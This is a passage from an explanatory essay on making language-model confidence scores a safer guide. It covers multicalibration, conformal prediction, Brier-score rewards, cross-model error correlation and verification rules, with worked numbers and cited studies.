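Human confidence is not a reliable standard. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that doctors greatly overestimated the probability that patients with a cough had pneumonia. By contrast, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain were well calibrated. A likely reason is that forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, while doctors may never learn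 what happened to a patient. People also tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones.

This is compatible with the argument, which is only against using confidence in place of evidence about a particular kind of question. People shouldn't choose a doctor because the doctor seems confident, and most don't. They rely on the doctor's training, licence and field, and perhaps on a second opinion. These provide the evidence that premise 2 requires, while a general impression of confidence does not. A chatbot user could have similar evidence if a developer published accuracy figures for each subject.

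A more difficult problem for the argument is its high threshold for accepting an answer. In the worked case, a critical answer has to be more than 98% likely to be right before accepting it is better than doing nothing. A doctor who is right 90% of the time would fail that test, though most people would follow such a doctor. They could be making a mistake, but it is more likely that doing nothing can also cause harm. A sick child needs treatment, and an eviction notice needs a reply. Once the user has to do something, the 98% threshold no longer applies, and what matters is whether the model is more accurate on that question than whoever else the user can ask. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time is a poor substitute for an available doctor who is right 90% of the time, however confident the chatbot sounds. But it is the better choice if nobody else is available and the user's own guess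 would be right half the time.

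## Ways to make confidence a safer guide

A developer who knows how accurate a model is on each kind of question can build those figures into the confidence score. In the worked case, 98% of the routine answers and 70% of the critical ones were right, or 95.2% overall. A program that reports 95.2% for every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the two kinds. If it reports 98% for routine answers and 70% for critical ones, a user who accepts everything above 90% accepts only the 900 routine answers, and the net value of the policy rises from −566 to +864.

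### Calibration inside every group

Multicalibration extends this idea to many groups that can overlap, since one question can be about both medicine and children. A confidence score is multicalibrated if, in every group on a list, the answers given any confidence level p are right a fraction p of the time. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, point out that a score can be calibrated overall but overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

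Detommaso and colleagues form groups of questions by clustering similar ones or by having a language model answer yes/no questions about each one. Their basic method starts with any confidence score and a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. A program finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, giving more weight to combinations with many answers. It shifts the scores there to match the actual accuracy, then looks for the next largest error. Because the groups overlap, one correction can disturb another, but the process always ends.

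The result covers only the groups on the list. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 400 answers, 100 of each kind in this table.

| | About children | About adults | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | 65 right | 95 right | 160 of 200 |
| **Other subjects** | 95 right | 65 right | 160 of 200 |
| **Both** | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 320 of 400 |

The confidence score is calibrated for medical questions as a whole and for questions about children as a whole, but only 65% of the answers about children's medicine are right. To calibrate the score for children's medicine, a developer has to list it as a separate group.

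Each group also needs its own answers marked right or wrong, roughly 320 at each confidence level to measure an accuracy of about 70% to within 5 percentage points. If a tenth of all questions are critical, a random sample would need about 3,200 marked answers to include 320 critical ones. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024), which uses groups of questions and answers, warns that its list of groups is fixed while the subjects people ask about may keep growing.

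Wang and Ni (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on 12,000 factual questions. Models were more accurate on questions with many right answers, but their estimated confidence was lower. For example, if a model names a moon of Jupiter ten times and answers "Io" five times and "Europa" five times, its sampling agreement is only 50%, although every answer is right. A single threshold above 50% would reject these answers but accept a misconception that the model repeats all ten times.

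Multicalibration is most useful for unfamiliar questions, as long as developers can recognise the kind of question and have marked examples of it. It could also help when a model answers from retrieved documents, by treating questions whose documents lack the answer as a group. It does much less for false premises and misconceptions, because a program has to flag a belief as possibly false before it can put the question in the right group.

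### Answer sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α and collects n questions with known answers. Each known answer gets a score for how badly it fits the model's output, such as 1 minus its token probability. The scores are sorted from lowest to highest, and the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, it is the 90th score. For a new question, the program returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

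If the 90th score is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a token probability of at least 0.15. If a model gives "Canberra" 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15, the set contains both. On average, at least 90% of such sets contain the right answer, even if the token probabilities are badly calibrated. This is guaranteed only if new questions come from the same mix as the marked ones.

The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold even when the sets do badly on one group of questions. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 98% of routine questions and 68% of critical ones. The overall rate is 95% if a tenth of the questions are critical, but falls to 83% if half are.

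Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, adjust the threshold when nobody knows the new mix. In one version, a classifier estimates the probability λₖ that a question belongs to group k. The program then chooses the lowest threshold q for which

Σₖ λₖ × mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where nₖ is the number of marked examples in group k and mₖ(q) is how many of them score no higher than q. If a question is certainly critical, only the critical examples set its threshold. The error rate then holds for any mix of the groups, provided that the classifier's own probabilities are multicalibrated. Another version needs no group labels and gives more weight to the marked examples whose text most resembles the new question.

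A test of the second version used Llama-3-8B and mixtures of trivia and school mathematics. The program had to flag a chosen share of the model's wrong answers. Across 100 mixtures, the share it caught stayed closer to the target than with ordinary conformal prediction. But trivia and mathematics are easy to tell apart, and a useful program must also avoid flagging correct answers, since flagging every answer would catch every error.

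This method handles changes in how common each kind of question is, but it offers no guarantee for a kind missing from the marked examples. A question with a false premise causes a different problem. No explanation of why the Sphinx is east of the Nile is right, because the Sphinx is west of it, so a larger set of answers only gives the user more wrong ones.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and rewarded it with

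c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01. Kalai and colleagues' t/(1−t) penalty teaches a model when to answer, while this reward also teaches it what number to give.

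With a Brier penalty, a model that gives an answer with probability p of being right earns the highest expected reward, p², when it states a confidence of p. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Some other scoring rules don't always reward choosing the likeliest answer. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 20% chance of being right expects about −0.30 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while one trained with the Brier penalty kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

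Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with documents, after removing some of the documents. On held-out questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence was 0.08, compared with 0.54 after ordinary training that rewarded only right answers. The AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.50. This is good evidence that the reward can teach a model to notice when documents lack the answer, but the training did not include documents that argue for a false answer.

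The results on unfamiliar questions were mixed. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, the model was right about 12% of the time, and the reward lowered its ECE from 0.88 to 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.30. The model from ordinary training was 85% to 100% confident about everything, which was close to its 91% accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The model trained with the Brier score was also right 91% of the time, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.09 of its calibration error, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

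In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The model attempts each training problem several times. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 0.75. The target for its confidence after reasoning is 1 if that attempt's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They trained two models on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested the confidence stated after reasoning on other subjects as well. The table shows the ECE of that confidence. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

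| Model and questions | Right with CALIBER | Ordinary training | Damani and colleagues' reward | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 78% | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| 30 billion parameters, mathematics | 82% | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
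| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Although the model had trained only on mathematics, its calibration carried over well to GPQA, but it carried over badly to SimpleQA. There, the larger model's stated confidence must have averaged between 35% and 45% on answers that were right 5% of the time. The AUROC was 0.673, so lower confidence was still some sign of a wrong answer. Outside mathematics, reasoning changed the smaller model's confidence only slightly, raising it by an average of 5 percentage points when the answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 when it was wrong. Stated confidence may therefore mostly reflect how hard a question looks, and questions with a popular but wrong answer can look easy.

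Both kinds of training need questions with known answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not. When the type of question seems to change, a program prompts the model to rate its own answer as true or false, and compares the probability of "true" for that answer with the probability for alternative answers. It then adjusts the model slightly to move its stated confidence towards the result. This lowered ECE by 56% to 78% on four small models. The method suits unfamiliar questions, but a model that has strongly learned a misconception will also rate it as true, and the program will then train the model to stay confident.

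### Asking a second model

A second model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys, since good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

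These figures seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model consistently repeated only 9.6% of the first one's fixed errors. But the two studies divide by different things. Kim and colleagues count only the questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues count all of the first model's fixed errors, including those on questions that the second model got right:

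share of errors repeated = share the second model also gets wrong × share of those with the same wrong answer.

Suppose the first model gets 100 questions wrong, the second gets 40 of those wrong too, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 40. The second model then repeats 24 of the first model's 100 errors. If it gives the same wrong answer on every attempt for only half of those 24, it consistently repeats 12. Tan and colleagues also used questions without answer options, which allow far more different wrong answers.

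A user who accepts an answer only when two models agree will still accept wrong answers that both models give. Suppose the second model is wrong on 40 of 100 questions and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of those. Then 24 errors pass the check. On harder questions, where the second model might be wrong on 90 of the 100, the same rate of agreement lets 54 errors pass. A second model therefore helps less with specialist questions that few models can answer, and with misconceptions that many models have learned from similar text.

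Combining the answers of several models doesn't necessarily prevent confidently wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

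A second model can also examine an answer without voting, as in Tan and colleagues' combined detector, but their method trains a new detector for each pair of models. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed *CHORD* to work on models it was not trained on. In their comparison, detectors trained on one model's hidden states were no better than chance on another model, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. Using how the hidden states of different words relate to each other instead raised the AUROC to 0.62 to 0.67, still below the figure of about 0.75 for semantic entropy. CHORD learns such relations from several models at once and outperformed the other detectors in tests on eight models. Such a detector could save developers from marking new answers each time they change models.

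### Switching off parts of the model

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, tried to remove the source of confident errors by switching off some attention heads, the components that pass information between words in the text. They used fewer than 50 marked answers to look for heads that supported wrong answers with a token probability of at least 0.5, and for heads that gave no support to right answers above that level. They then switched off the six to eight heads with the strongest effects. The method takes about a minute to set up and adds no time to later answers.

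On medical entrance-exam questions, ECE fell to about 0.04 in all three models tested. It was about 0.06 with temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all of a model's probabilities by one fitted number. On a general-knowledge test, the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy hardly changed on either test.

The method was meant to address confident errors, but it had a larger effect on correct answers in which the model had too little confidence. Switching off only the heads linked to confident errors reduced accuracy to 20.4% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads was about as harmful, so the damage doesn't show that the heads linked to confident errors have a special role. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.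 They give little reason to expect that a model's confident errors come from a few parts that developers can safely remove.

### Rules that ignore confidence

A system can also follow rules that apply regardless of the model's confidence. It can always retrieve documents for specialist questions, check a question's premise before answering, or require a person to verify an answer when an error would have serious consequences. The table estimates the drawbacks of each rule for 1,000 questions, a tenth of them specialist and a tenth critical. It assumes that a search or an extra call to the model takes five seconds and that a person takes five minutes to verify an answer. The premise figures use the rates at which Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, rejected false premises and accepted true ones in Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's experiment.

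| Rule | Extra time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve documents for every specialist question | 100 searches, about 8 minutes | 100% |
| Check every premise, and ask the user about any that fail | 1,000 calls, about 83 minutes | 67% at first, because the system queries 328 questions |
| Verify every critical answer | 100 checks, about 8 hours | 90% at once, the rest after a check |

Of the three methods, retrieval takes the fewest resources. In She and colleagues' main experiment, it helped most on specialist medical questions, where the model's confidence predicted correctness no better than chance, but about three-quarters of the answers to those questions were still wrong. Retrieval can also correct misconceptions and outdated facts, because models usually follow a document that contradicts what they would otherwise say. This makes it risky when the document is false.

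Of these rules, only checking premises directly targets false ones, but most of the 328 questions that the system queries have true premises. Asking "Are you sure the Sphinx is east of the Nile?" does less harm than a confident correction, because users with a true belief can say yes. Users with a false belief may also say yes, so the question should come with a source. A developer could limit the rule to fields such as law, where false premises may be more common and more harmful.

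Verification takes the most time but can catch errors of every kind. In the worked case, a check subtracted half a unit of value and always gave the right answer. Verifying only the critical answers brings the total value to +914, because routine answers still contribute 864 and each critical answer adds half a unit. Verifying everything gives only +500. If users recognise just half of the critical questions, the total falls to +174. A developer can reduce this problem by basing the rule on the subject, so that every answer about a drug dose comes with a prompt to check it against a named reference, whether or not the user sees a risk. The reference also has to be independent of the model. A second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake, and a web search may lead back to the page the mistake came from.
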